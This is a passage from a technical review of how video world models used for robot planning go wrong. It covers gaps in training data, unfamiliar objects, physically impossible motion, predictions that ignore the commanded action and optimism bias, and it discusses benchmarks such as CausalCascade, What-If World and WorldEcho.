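Besides recommending better data, Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a matter of data coverage, and that gaps in coverage cause all three modes. Their strongest evidence is that, with the same model design and size, new recordings removed nearly all of the reconstruction gap, and balanced sampling improved every measure on familiar tasks. Results from DINO-WM are consistent with this. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 94 per cent of Push-T trials based on expert recordings, but in only 12 per cent when the states to reach came from random behaviour. The task looked the same, so the unfamiliar states are a plausible cause, although some of them may have been harder to reach.

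The number of training frames per task barely predicted failure, with an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergent scenes. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a thousand frames of the same corner of a maze cover very little. Distance to the nearest training examples did better, at 0.81 and 0.73, but still worse than the model's own signals. Hansen and Wang also map the tokenizer residual on four tasks and find it highest at the edges of the region the data covers. The residual is itself an estimate of error, so the maps are weaker evidence than a comparison with real outcomes would be. Unless researchers choose a measure of coverage in advance, they can attribute almost any failure to missing data afterward.

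The design of the tokenizer could matter too. Hansen and Wang tried four tokenizers that other developers had trained on far larger datasets. The best, from the video generator Wan 2.1, reached 36.5 decibels on the familiar tasks and 36.6 on the unseen ones. Its broader training data may explain why it did about as well on both, as the coverage account predicts. But these tokenizers also differ from Hansen and Wang's own in design and training method, so the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the data. For example, Hansen and Wang trained theirs to fill in hidden patches, which may encourage it to complete an unfamiliar maze with familiar walls.

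Experiments that hold the training data fixed suggest that model design matters. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) compares DINO-WM with a version that learns a different representation, intended to leave out parts of the picture that don't affect the task. Both were trained on only 1,000 Push-T samples. Across five visual changes, DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6 per cent of its success rate, and the other version lost 7.8 per cent. With no visual change, DINO-WM did better, succeeding 48 per cent of the time compared with 36 per cent for the other version.

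*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) tested models on scenes with moving distractors, objects that have nothing to do with the task, after training each model on scenes with the same level of distraction. This training did not reliably restore planning, especially when there were many distractors, a result that is harder to explain by gaps in the training data alone. At the highest level of distraction, the paper's own model, which uses a description of the task to select what to represent, kept 83.8 per cent of its success rate without distractors, while the other models kept 42.0 per cent on average. More training data might still have closed the gap.

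Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they tested only one size of model and only simulated tasks. They leave open whether the findings hold for models with billions of parameters, or for real robots with noisy sensors and partly hidden scenes. Testing one size also gives no direct evidence against the view that larger models would hallucinate less. The experiments do establish that missing data causes many of these failures and that well-chosen recordings reduce them. The claim that data explains all hallucination goes beyond this evidence, and the distractor experiments count against it.

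### Unfamiliar objects in view

Small changes in a scene's appearance can make a plan fail. In the Push-T tests by Maes and colleagues, two world models that learned their own encoders succeeded in 50.8 per cent of trials on states from random behaviour. When the background changed colour, both models' success rates fell to 6 per cent. The rate for DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained encoder, fell from 20 to 10 per cent. One of the models coped better with green backgrounds, possibly because the target in the training scenes was green. The models tolerated a few extra squares in the picture, but success dropped quickly as more appeared.

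Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, studied the problem on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had to pick up a green pepper and put it in a pan. An imitation policy proposed several plans, the world model DINO-WM predicted the outcome of each, and the vision-language model GPT-4o rejected unsafe plans and chose among the rest. Chen and colleagues had trained DINO-WM on 500 recordings from this kitchen. They then put three objects on the table that did not appear in those recordings: a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker.

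The new objects warped or vanished within a few predicted frames. In one case an obstacle disappeared from the rollout, and GPT-4o accepted a plan that would have caused a collision with it. Familiar objects were also affected: the pepper disappeared from one rollout, and another showed a successful grasp where the real one failed. Chen and colleagues attribute the distortion to the dynamics model, which has learned to carry familiar features forward but loses unfamiliar ones. The decoder is probably not the main cause, because they had adapted it to recordings that included unfamiliar objects.

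One remedy edits the image that the world model receives without changing the model. The world model first predicts the outcome of an ordinary movement. GPT-4o compares the first and fifth frames and lists the objects that have disappeared or changed unnaturally. A segmentation program finds these objects in the camera image, and an inpainting program replaces them with plausible background. The world model then predicts the outcomes of the candidate plans from the edited image. The system pastes the removed objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to decide what should be in front.

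In ten trials per method, this raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent and cut collisions from 40 to 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues also tried a cautious alternative that rejects any prediction too far from the training data. It had the same collision rate but never completed the task. Each trial counts for 10 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The predicted images also improved. The structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means identical pictures, rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Part of that gain is automatic, because the system copies the unfamiliar objects from the camera image instead of predicting them. Chen and colleagues therefore removed those objects from both the real and the predicted frames before comparing them. SSIM still rose from 0.63 to 0.79, and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, fell from 0.14 to 0.09, so the robot and the pepper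 were easier to predict without unfamiliar objects in the input.

The method depends on the new object becoming visibly distorted. If the object looks stable but the model mispredicts its effect on the scene, GPT-4o has no distortion to flag. The method also works only for objects that stay still, since the system pastes them back where they were. It assumes the robot should never touch them. If the arm had to push the box aside to reach the pepper, the predicted video would show the gripper passing through the box, and GPT-4o could reject the only plan that works.

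## Physically impossible motion and interaction

A dynamics model can start from a correctly encoded scene and still predict motion that no real object could make. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* closely examines 90 generated videos of domino chains, seesaws and balls falling through pegs. All 90 differed from a physics simulation of the same scene.

Some violations of physics affect the objects themselves. In one generated video, a ball vanishes while falling through pegs. In others, one ball becomes several, or the balls in a seesaw scene change size. Objects can also merge, as when a gripper touches a mug and the two become a single shape in the next frame. If a planner scores a push by the mug's position, it has no mug to locate when the mug vanishes or merges with the gripper, and more than one when the mug is duplicated.

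Objects also pass through each other, which was the most common physical plausibility fault among the robot videos in *RoboGaze*. A gripper might go in one side of the mug and come out the other without moving it.

Objects in generated video may not respond to contact, or may respond before it happens. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated hammer that hits a nail repeatedly without driving it in. In two of the domino videos, parts of the chain start to move before anything strikes them.

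Generated videos can also get falls, bounces and momentum wrong. One ball starts to fall and then rises by itself, another bounces off a peg in the wrong direction, and a seesaw tilts the wrong way for its load. Other effects have no visible cause. Li and colleagues describe a walnut that suddenly cracks although nothing has pressed on it.

Motion without a cause appeared in 51 of the 90 inspected videos, and a wrong response to a collision or a loss of support appeared in 47. Duplicated objects appeared in 10, and sudden jumps in position in 7. The videos show only four scenes, so these counts are a poor guide to how often each fault occurs elsewhere.

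### Why training allows impossible motion

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) defines a physically coherent video as one whose frames show a sequence of states z, such as positions and speeds, that obeys a physical law F. Each state follows from the one before by z_{t+1} = z_t + δF(z_t), where δ is the time between frames. A rendering process R turns each state into its frame, I_t = R(z_t).

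Video models are trained to minimize the difference between their output and real video, averaged over the whole clip, with no separate check that the motion is physically possible. Suppose a clip has 30 frames of 256 patches each, and the contact between a gripper and a mug takes up 4 patches in 3 of the frames. The contact is then 12 of 7,680 patches, or 0.16 per cent. A wrong contact also puts the mug in the wrong place afterward, which adds to the error, but the mug is also a small part of the picture. A model can therefore have a low average error in training and still often get the contact wrong.

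Mugs do not vanish in real videos, so a model that matched those videos perfectly would not generate vanishing mugs in similar scenes. But the training loss does not determine which rule the model has learned for other scenes. Li and colleagues hypothesize that video models learn a hammer driving a nail as one familiar visual pattern, without separating the properties that make it work, such as the hammer's rigidity. Kang and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in much more tightly controlled experiments.

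### A law or the nearest example

Kang and colleagues used a physics simulator to make simple two-dimensional videos, because errors in motion are hard to measure in real footage. Each video shows a coloured ball crossing the frame at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball with some sideways speed falling under gravity. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos, so they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the training data contained. A model received the first three frames, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest of the 32-frame video.

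The error is the average difference between the balls' true speeds and their speeds in the generated frames, where the balls were located by colour. For a ball at constant speed, the best-trained model had an error of 0.012 when the test speeds and sizes lay within the training range. Measuring the speeds in a perfect video gave an error of 0.010, so the model had almost no room to improve within that range. Outside it, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

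More data did not close the gap. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model did no better. The tokenizer probably did not cause these errors, since Kang and colleagues had confirmed that it encoded and decoded these videos accurately.

The errors suggest that the models were copying training examples. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls moving from left to right. Given a slow ball, it generated a faster one. They trained another model on the same videos and their mirror images, in which the balls moved from right to left. Given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn round and move left. Poor extrapolation could explain the extra speed, but the reversal is hard to explain unless particular training videos influenced the result.

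Another test compared how strongly different properties of an object influence a model's predictions. A model trained on red balls and blue squares was given the first frames of a video showing a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, it kept the object's colour and changed its shape to match the training examples, so red squares became balls and blue balls became squares. Across all the pairs of properties tested, colour had the most influence on which training examples the model followed, then size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be why video generators so often fail to preserve the shape of objects.

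The models did much better on cases between their training examples than on cases beyond them. When the training data contained only very slow and very fast balls, the predicted speed of a medium-speed ball drifted toward one extreme or the other. As Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the models began to predict the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, errors also stayed small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples.

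Models trained on enough combinations of objects could also usually generate physically plausible videos of new combinations. In one experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged 67 per cent of the videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the rate was 24 per cent.

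If a planner considers a push faster than any in the recordings, the model may generate the result of a recorded push instead, and the planner has no sign that anything is wrong. But Kang and colleagues trained small models on very simple videos. Their largest had 456 million parameters, whereas LTX-2, a recent open video generator, has about 19 billion. More data and larger models didn't help within the sizes they tried, but might still help at larger scales.

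### Chains of cause and effect

Later studies have mostly tested large models that other groups had trained. These researchers usually don't know everything in a model's training data, so they can't tell where its training range ends the way Kang and colleagues did. They can still test whether the model predicts the course of events correctly.

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* introduces CausalCascade, a test with 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one scene, a ball sets a seesaw moving, which leads to a chain of falling dominoes. Nine open video models generated the rest of each scene from its first frame and a text description. A physics simulator supplied the correct video.

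The main measures compare where motion occurs in two videos. Spatial overlap is the area where both videos show motion, divided by the area where at least one does. It averaged 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the motion also had to occur at the right time, the average fell to 0.043. The best model on both measures, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 and 0.080. The models were better at putting motion in the right part of the picture than at generating the right sequence of movements.

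Describing the whole chain of events in the prompt helped the models generate the right events more than the right motion. The average score from an automated evaluator, which answered questions about what happened in each video, rose from 0.193 to 0.325. The overlap in place and time between the generated videos and the correct ones rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Stretching and compressing the generated videos in time to fit the correct ones raised the overlap to 0.104, so mistimed motion did not explain most of the mismatch.

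Low overlap scores may include some videos that show a possible but different outcome, because only one video per scene counts as correct and a tiny difference at the first peg can send a bouncing ball along a very different route. The inspection of 90 videos, ten from each model, is more informative about what went wrong, because people watched all of each video and identified the first clear error.

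In 43 videos, the first error was an event that failed to happen or happened wrongly, such as a ball that never started to roll. In another 33, the scene itself broke down first, such as when a ramp lost its shape. These two types account for 84 per cent of first errors. Only 8 videos first went wrong in how one event led to another, 4 in the order of events, and 2 in the outcome.

The first errors show that most of the 90 videos went wrong before there was a proper causal chain to continue. Events later followed the wrong causal path in 52 videos, and 26 had trouble with the progress of time or with reaching and keeping the final state. Counting all visible faults, instead of only the first in each video, would suggest that models mainly struggle with causal chains. Few videos got far enough to test whether models can handle the chain when the scene stays coherent.

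Twelve videos contained a shortcut, in which a later event happened without the step that should have caused it. Shortcuts are particularly risky for planning because a planner that checks only the last frame can miss them. For example, if the last domino falls without being hit, the planner would count the action as a success.

### Scores on filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, an established benchmark, uses 66 real rather than simulated experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed in two takes from three camera views. In the video-to-video version, as *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes it, a model receives three seconds of video and must predict the next five. In the image-to-video version, it receives a picture and a description.

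A revised version, *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), corrects ambiguous prompts and problems in the reference material. The score averages four measures: overlap in space, overlap in space and time, overlap weighted by the amount of motion, and pixel error. The benchmark scales these by how much two real takes of the same experiment differ, so a score of 100 would mean that a generated video matches the real footage about as closely as a second real take does.

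The highest image-to-video score found is 45.5, which *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports for its own model. The model ranked first of 17 in a comparison based on the leaderboard of 16 September 2026, but its developers ran the test themselves, so an independent run would be stronger evidence. They also found that captions describing the physics of a scene improved two other video models more than ordinary captions did.

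The component scores in *Physics-IQ Verified* show the same weakness as CausalCascade. Grok Video scored 34.8 overall, with 52.7 for motion in the right place but only 21.4 for motion in the right place at the right time. Small differences between models need careful interpretation, because changing only the prompt style lowered Cosmos3-N's score from 29.1 to 23.3.

Developers can improve the output without retraining the model by generating several videos and keeping the one that a separate program rates most plausible. *GEOPHYS* tests this with up to 16 candidates. The method can help a planner avoid videos with floating mugs or sudden jumps, but it helps less if all the candidates show a mug sliding smoothly to the wrong place.

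### Ordinary and improvised tools

The experiments with coloured balls raise the question of whether large models also depend on familiar examples. Li and colleagues studied this using 80 everyday tasks with tools. Each task had one ordinary tool, two improvised tools that would also work, and two that would not. For driving a nail, a hammer is the ordinary tool, and a heavy hardcover book might also work. For cutting a carrot, a sponge would not work.

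Li and colleagues tested four video models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1. They prompted the models to show what would happen, without revealing the answer. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every video with a checklist. Some checklist items covered the tool's use and its result, and interaction accuracy is the share of these items that the video satisfied. With an impossible tool, a correct video had to show the attempt failing. The table gives the human ratings.

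| Video model | Ordinary tool | Improvised tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51% | 28% | 30% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 47% | 34% | 20% |

All four models did worse with improvised tools, which fits the idea that they depend on familiar pairs of tool and task. When a book was used as a hammer, it could start out rigid and then behave like something soft. Stating the right outcome in the prompt hardly helped. For improvised tools, accuracy fell slightly in three models and rose from 28 to 36 per cent in Wan 2.2.

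Li and colleagues conclude that interaction accuracy and physical realism decline most, and that the main problem is therefore a weak grasp of what objects can do. Their human ratings only partly support this. Averaged over the four video models, interaction accuracy fell from 62.5 per cent with ordinary tools to 34 per cent with impossible ones. Instruction adherence, which measures whether the video shows the right objects with the right properties and proportions, fell just as far, from 67 to 35 per cent. Some videos may have failed because the model drew the requested tool incorrectly, rather than because it got the physics wrong.

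Even the ordinary tools caused many errors, most often unrealistic motion, such as a hammer that suddenly touches the nail without being swung. A robot planner that uses only familiar tools would avoid part of the problem, but far from all of it.

### What a frame doesn't show

Some wrong predictions come from missing information. A full mug and an empty one can look the same from the side, and a wooden ball can look like a painted steel one. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) use this ambiguity to argue against relying on video prediction for robots.

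Thorpe and colleagues argue that the result of an action depends on properties such as mass, friction and viscosity, and that different combinations of these can produce the same or nearly the same frames until the robot acts. Training a model to predict frames therefore doesn't teach it to distinguish these combinations, and more video of the same kind won't help if it never shows the difference. They conclude that a model for robots has to represent or estimate the properties its task depends on.

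Thorpe and colleagues used simulated scenes that look almost the same but differ in their physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a cup of water, and whether the cup tips over depends on the ball's mass, the height it is released from and the amount of water. The video model LTX-2 received the first frame and a detailed description, but in the video it generated, neither the ball nor the cup moved correctly after contact. In another scene, a planner based on V-JEPA 2 chose how a robot arm should push a wall. The researchers ran the chosen movements in a physics simulator and found that the planner did not reliably adapt them when the wall behaved like concrete.

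These illustrations have a few examples each and don't give success rates. In some of them, it is unclear whether the model is poor or the task is impossible. If two walls look the same and the model has no record of earlier contact with either, no predictor could choose the right push for both, so the planner needs more information.

Kang and colleagues found that their models generated plausible videos with the wrong result when a ball approached a gap of nearly its own size. Whether the ball fits can depend on a difference of about one pixel, which is hard to judge from images alone.

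A model can infer some hidden properties from earlier motion. Kang and colleagues' models did this for speed, which a single frame doesn't show. Given three frames, their predictions were nearly perfect within the training range. Now suppose a mug leaves the gripper at speed v and slides until friction stops it. It travels a distance d = v² / (2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second, it slides 6.4 centimetres if μ is 0.2 and 3.2 centimetres if μ is 0.4. A video of one such slide records both v and d, which is enough information for a model to infer the friction.

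The robot can't determine the mug's mass from the same slide, because mass cancels out of the equation. It would have to measure the force of its push, or knock the mug into an object of known mass and compare the speeds before and after. A model that receives only frames of the mug standing still can't infer either friction or mass from motion.

Thorpe and colleagues accept much of this reply. They write that rich interaction, targeted measurements or strong prior knowledge may make the hidden properties recoverable, but that current training often lacks them. One of their own examples uses earlier motion to recover a hidden property. A robot makes a test pour with an unknown liquid, and a program simulates the pour with different viscosities to find the one that best matches how fast the glass filled, how much liquid remained and how much spilled. The planner then uses that viscosity to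 pour half a glass. This narrows the claim that predicting observations is inadequate to cases where the observations don't contain the evidence or the model hasn't been trained to use it.

Current models can produce the wrong motion even when they are given the relevant information, so hidden properties don't explain all their failures. CausalCascade includes 75 pairs of scenes that differ only in the mass of one object, and the prompts reflected the difference. The best model scored 0.036 out of 1 for changing the motion in the right places. When the change was visible in the first frame, because an object was missing, moved or resized, the best scores were still only between 0.045 and 0.055.

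Thorpe and colleagues instead propose assembling a model for each question from parts such as a physics simulator, a learned predictor and a program that estimates the unknown properties. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to choose the parts automatically.

### Which violations change the action

A physically impossible prediction changes the planner's choice only if it changes which candidate action scores best. Suppose the planner compares two pushes by how close each leaves a mug to a target. Push A would leave the mug 7 centimetres away, but in the predicted video the mug sticks to the gripper without support and ends up 1 centimetre away. The model correctly predicts that push B would leave it 3 centimetres away. The planner chooses A, so the mug ends up 4 centimetres farther from the target than it would have with B. If the same error had put the mug 5 centimetres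 away in the video instead of 1, the planner would still have chosen B.

Contact errors are dangerous because they change the predicted outcomes that the planner scores, and because they can differ from one candidate push to another. A gripper may pass through a mug in one predicted video and catch it in another. Wrong friction or mass can cause similar problems, since an error in either can affect hard and gentle pushes differently.

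If the planner locates the mug and ignores the rest of the picture, a flickering background usually doesn't change which plan it chooses. A bowl at the far end of the table that slowly loses its shape usually doesn't either, unless the arm has to pass close to it. In that case, the planner could choose a path that hits the real bowl. If the planner compares whole images with a picture of the goal, flicker can affect the score, which can change the choice if some candidate plans produce more flicker than others.

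## Predicted futures that do not follow the action

A predicted video can look flawless but show the result of a different action from the one commanded. This may be the worst fault for planning, because a planner that generates 300 rollouts does so to compare the effects of 300 different pushes.

*Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in grasping. An instruction to pick up an object can lead to a firm grip, a missed contact or an object that never moves, depending on how the robot carries out the instruction. A model that has only learned what grasping usually looks like will predict the usual result in all three cases.

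### One expert action per scene

Most robot recordings show skilled people or programs doing the task. Suppose that whenever a mug stood in a certain place, the expert pushed it at about the same speed. A model trained on these recordings receives the first frame and the action, but the frame alone is enough to predict roughly what the expert did next. A model that ignores the action can therefore predict the video almost as well as one that uses it.

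The expert's pushes vary a little, so the action carries some information. Suppose these variations spread the mug's stopping point by 0.5 centimetres, while factors the model can't predict spread it by 2 centimetres. Using the action perfectly would then lower the mean squared error in the mug's position from 4.25 to 4 square centimetres, or by 6 per cent. The mug also fills only a small part of the frame, so the effect on the total training loss is smaller still.

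Yang and colleagues express this idea by splitting a model's predictions into two factors:

p(v | o₀, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o₀) · p_residual(v | o₀, a)

Here v is the predicted video, o₀ the first frame and a the sequence of actions. The first factor, the scene prior, depends only on how the scene looks. The second adjusts the prediction to the actions. The equation fits any model, because the second factor can contain whatever the first leaves out. The substantive claim is their hypothesis that, after training on mostly successful recordings, the second factor is too weak to change the predicted outcome.

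In the recordings, a typical push moves the mug 14 centimetres. A hard push would move it 18 centimetres and a gentle one 10. Suppose the scene prior is a bell curve centred on 14 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2.1 centimetres, and the action-dependent factor is a bell curve centred on the true distance with a standard deviation of 6.3. The average prediction lies between the two centres, closer to that of the narrower curve, and in this case the true distance gets a tenth of the weight. The model therefore predicts 14.4 centimetres for the hard push and 13.6 for the gentle one, a difference of 0.8 centimetres when the real difference is 8.

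### What a weak response costs

Suppose the planner wants the push that sends the mug farther. The hard push is right, and on average the model agrees. But each rollout starts from random noise, and in this example repeated rollouts of the same push scatter with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The difference between one rollout of each push then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 centimetres, which is much larger than the 0.8 centimetres that the planner needs to detect. The probability of choosing the wrong push is

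Φ(−0.8 / 2.83) ≈ 0.39,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. So the planner makes the wrong choice in about 39 per cent of single comparisons, when a coin toss would be wrong in 50. A model that showed the full 8 centimetres, with the same noise, would mislead it in only 0.2 per cent. Each wrong choice costs 8 centimetres, so the average regret is about 3 centimetres with the weak response and a fifth of a millimetre with the full one.

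Averaging more rollouts reduces the error rate, but slowly. With 16 rollouts per push, the noise falls to a quarter and the error rate to about 13 per cent. Reaching 0.2 per cent takes 100 rollouts per push, because a response ten times weaker needs 100 times as many rollouts for the same error rate. A planner with 300 candidates would have to generate 30,000 rollouts in each round of its search.

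Starting both rollouts from the same noise takes less compute, provided the noise shifts both predictions in the same direction. If the predictions' errors had a correlation of 0.9, one rollout of each push would mislead the planner about 19 per cent of the time.

Neither method corrects the predicted distances. Suppose the mug has to stop on a mark 18 centimetres away. The hard push would do that, but the model predicts 14.4 centimetres, so the planner searches for a harder push. If the predicted distance kept rising at a tenth of the real rate, the model would predict 18 centimetres only for a push that actually sends the mug 54 centimetres, which could easily be off the table.

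### Two prompts, one video

The most direct test is to change the action, keep the scene the same and compare the two predictions. In What-If World, Cai and colleagues did this with 319 pairs of text prompts for real frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings. A prompt might describe a car braking hard, but never where it stops. Nine video models generated both videos for every pair of prompts, which gave 2,871 pairs of videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them and agreed with human labels on 82 per cent of decisions, close to the 84 per cent agreement between people.

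The endings of the two videos differed in the right way in only about 25 per cent of pairs. In about 43 per cent, the judge saw no difference between the actions in the two videos. Grok Imagine did best, with the right difference in 45 per cent of its pairs, compared with 11 per cent for CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo.

Video models can fail to change the outcome correctly when the action or conditions change. In one pair of prompts, a gripper either closed around a marker or closed in mid-air before reaching it, but both generated videos showed the gripper picking up the marker. In a driving scene, a model showed snow on the slippery road, but the car stopped in the same distance as on dry asphalt. In one group of overtaking scenes, every HunyuanVideo video had plausible physics, but no pair of videos diverged as it should have.

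Models responded best to changes with large visible effects. Among the variables a planner controls, they produced the right difference in 40 per cent of pairs that varied force or speed, 31 per cent of those that varied position and 15 per cent of those that varied timing. The figures were lower for friction (14 per cent) and an object's mass (7 per cent), which may not be visible in the first frame.

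Working out what would happen was only part of the models' difficulty. When Cai and colleagues added the expected result to Grok Imagine's prompts, its score for ending in the right difference rose by only about 7 percentage points. The two scores cover slightly different sets of tests, but if the model's only problem were predicting the physics, telling it the result should have helped more.

The benchmark's headline score makes weak models look better than they are. It averages four checks on each pair, one of which tests whether the background stayed the same. A model that returned the same video twice would pass that check, fail the other three and score 25 per cent. The four open models averaged 28 per cent. HunyuanVideo scored 25 per cent on the overtaking scenes by passing only the background check.

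Anyone who had the prompt could see many of these failures. In 70 per cent of pairs, at least one video failed the check on whether it showed the requested action. Failures that showed up only when the two videos were compared were much rarer. But a robot's commands are lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by eye whether a video shows a push of 0.3 or 0.4 metres per second.

### Commands that no expert gave

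*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tests models that take such numbers as input. Its benchmark, WorldEcho, contains 1,750 action sequences for 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. Some are expert actions in their original scenes. The rest are expert actions moved to another scene, expert actions with small changes, actions chosen by a learned policy, and actions drawn from everything the robot can feasibly do. The researchers ran every sequence in the simulator, including those that fail at the task, so they had a correct video for each.

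To compare a generated video with the correct one, they used an inverse dynamics model to read the position and orientation of both grippers in each frame. On the simulator's own videos, the model's readings were off by 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on average. They measured the distance between the generated and correct paths, allowing for small differences in timing. A video with a blurred picture, jerky motion, a missing gripper or a broken arm received a fixed penalty instead, because a path read from it would be unreliable.

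Chen and colleagues trained six models on expert recordings, and all six did worse on the other actions than on the expert's. The path error grew by 1 to 3.5 centimetres, although these are not pure distances because the measure also counts rotation. The share of videos that failed the visual check grew by 3 to 7 percentage points. A planner could screen out videos in which the arm looks broken, but not those in which it moves smoothly along the wrong path. An extra error of 2 centimetres may be enough to turn a push on the body of the mug into a push on its handle.

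WorldEcho measures only the arm, so it misses cases where a model moves the arm correctly but leaves the mug where it was. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured objects and grippers separately in simulated grasps, many of which went wrong because the gripper was shifted, rotated or closed at the wrong moment. It compared each prediction with a still picture of the first frame. For Cosmos3 Nano, a world model from NVIDIA, the error in the gripper's position was 38 per cent lower than the still picture's, but the error in the object's position was only 3 per cent lower.

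None of the five pretrained models tested did much better with objects. The best had an error 10.4 per cent below the still picture's, and two had larger errors than the still picture. The predicted objects tended to stay near where they started, even when the real outcome was a push or a turn. A planner that scores the mug's position would therefore give nearly the same score to every push.

This limits how much engineers gain by making the action easier to read. For example, World Action Planner draws a skeleton into its frames that largely determines where the arm goes, but the network still has to learn what the arm does to the mug. Wang and colleagues point out that such drawings also require engineers to calibrate every camera.

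### Making the prediction depend on the action

Chen and colleagues also propose a three-part remedy, WorldSync. The simplest part is to train the model on simulated actions of the other four kinds in WorldEcho as well as expert recordings, so that each scene is no longer paired with only one action. A few real recordings keep the pictures realistic.

The second part is an extra network that uses the video model's internal features to predict how both grippers will move. It never receives the commands, so it can predict correctly only if the video model has already used them. The engineers remove the extra network after training.

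The third part trains the model on differences. Two recordings, A and B, start from the same frame but contain different actions. The model receives the same pure noise ε for both. In its version of flow matching, the network should output the noise minus the clean video, ε − x₀. Subtracting one target from the other cancels the noise and leaves only the difference between the two real videos, so the added loss is

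‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²,

where v_A and v_B are the network's outputs and x_A and x_B are the latents of the two clean videos. If the model ignores the action, its outputs are identical and the loss equals the whole squared difference between the videos. With the two pushes, counting only the mug's distance, a model that showed 0.8 of the 8 centimetres would have a loss of 7.2², or about 52. Ignoring the action completely would give 64, so the loss rewards even a small improvement in the response. Ordinary training on expert recordings hardly does.

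In a test on ten tasks, the broader data lowered the combined error (path error plus visual penalties) by 25 per cent. Adding both the extra network and the loss on differences lowered it by a further 27 per cent.

Across all 50 tasks, the added components made less difference. WorldSync scored 0.0234, and DreamDojo, a rival model trained on the same broader data, scored 0.0237. Cosmos-Predict2.5, also trained on that data, followed the correct paths more closely than WorldSync, with a path error of 0.0127 against 0.0176. However, more of its videos failed the visual check, so which model ranks first depends on the size of the penalty for failing.

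The case for broader data is stronger because it lowered the combined error of all six models by 19 to 48 per cent. However, the new training actions were of the same kinds as the test actions, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of action that neither set contains.

Chen and colleagues then used WorldSync's rollouts to train policies. On four tasks with real robots, these policies succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often than policies trained with CtrlWorld. For example, the success rate for putting two pens in a holder rose from 72 to 88 per cent with WorldSync and fell to 64 per cent with CtrlWorld. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so one trial changes it by 4 percentage points. CtrlWorld had trained only on expert recordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the broader data from that of the new losses.

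Wang and colleagues froze MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters, and trained an added component with 0.34 per cent as many parameters on about 65 hours of robot video. The component feeds the commanded gripper movements into every layer of the generator. Adapting the generator to robot video without the commands was not enough to make its predictions reliable.

Wang and colleagues gained the most from changing which noise levels the training emphasized. When a diffusion model generates a video, the early steps, with the most noise, determine the layout and motion, including whether the gripper touches the mug. The later steps mostly fill in the appearance. Wang and colleagues moved more than half of the training signal to noise levels of 0.9 and above, where 1 is pure noise. This raised the validation score by about 7 points, while more elaborate ways of feeding in the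 action added little.

On WorldOracle, a benchmark that compares predictions with recordings of what real robots did, their model scored 73.5 on the main test with one two-armed robot. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 55.0 and DreamDojo 52.2, after training on tens of thousands of hours. The result suggests that a strong video generator already has much of what it needs but lacks the link to the action. Because WorldOracle scores agreement with the action the robot carried out, a good score does not show how well the model would distinguish between two different actions from the same starting frame.

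### Success after actions that should fail

A model with a strong scene prior tends to predict the usual outcome for a scene, whatever the robot does. If nearly all the training recordings show successes, the model will predict success even when the commanded action would fail. This would explain optimism bias. For example, if a command closes the gripper too weakly to hold a mug, the real mug slips out, but the model shows the gripper lifting it, as in nearly every training recording.

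Yang and colleagues define the bias as the share of failing actions after which the model shows success:

OB = E[Y(v̂⁻, g)], over cases where the real outcome is failure.

The term v̂⁻ is the predicted video for a failing action, and Y is 1 if the video shows the robot reaching goal g and 0 otherwise. The metric is 0 if the model always shows the failure and 1 if it never does.

The failing actions are working actions changed in one of six ways: the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, trembles on contact, tilts its wrist, or overshoots on the approach. The first frame stays the same. For models that take text, the same mistakes are described in words. The expected failure is inferred from basic physics, not from a recording of the failed attempt. If a tilted wrist would have held the object, a model that correctly predicts success is therefore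 counted as biased.

The table shows the main results for all twelve model configurations. "Ordinary tasks completed" is the share of normal commands for which the video showed the task done. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and "GR1" marks models further trained on recordings of a humanoid robot.

| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 | Motor commands | 14% | 51.3% |
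| DreamDojo, 14 | Motor commands | 18% | 87.2% |
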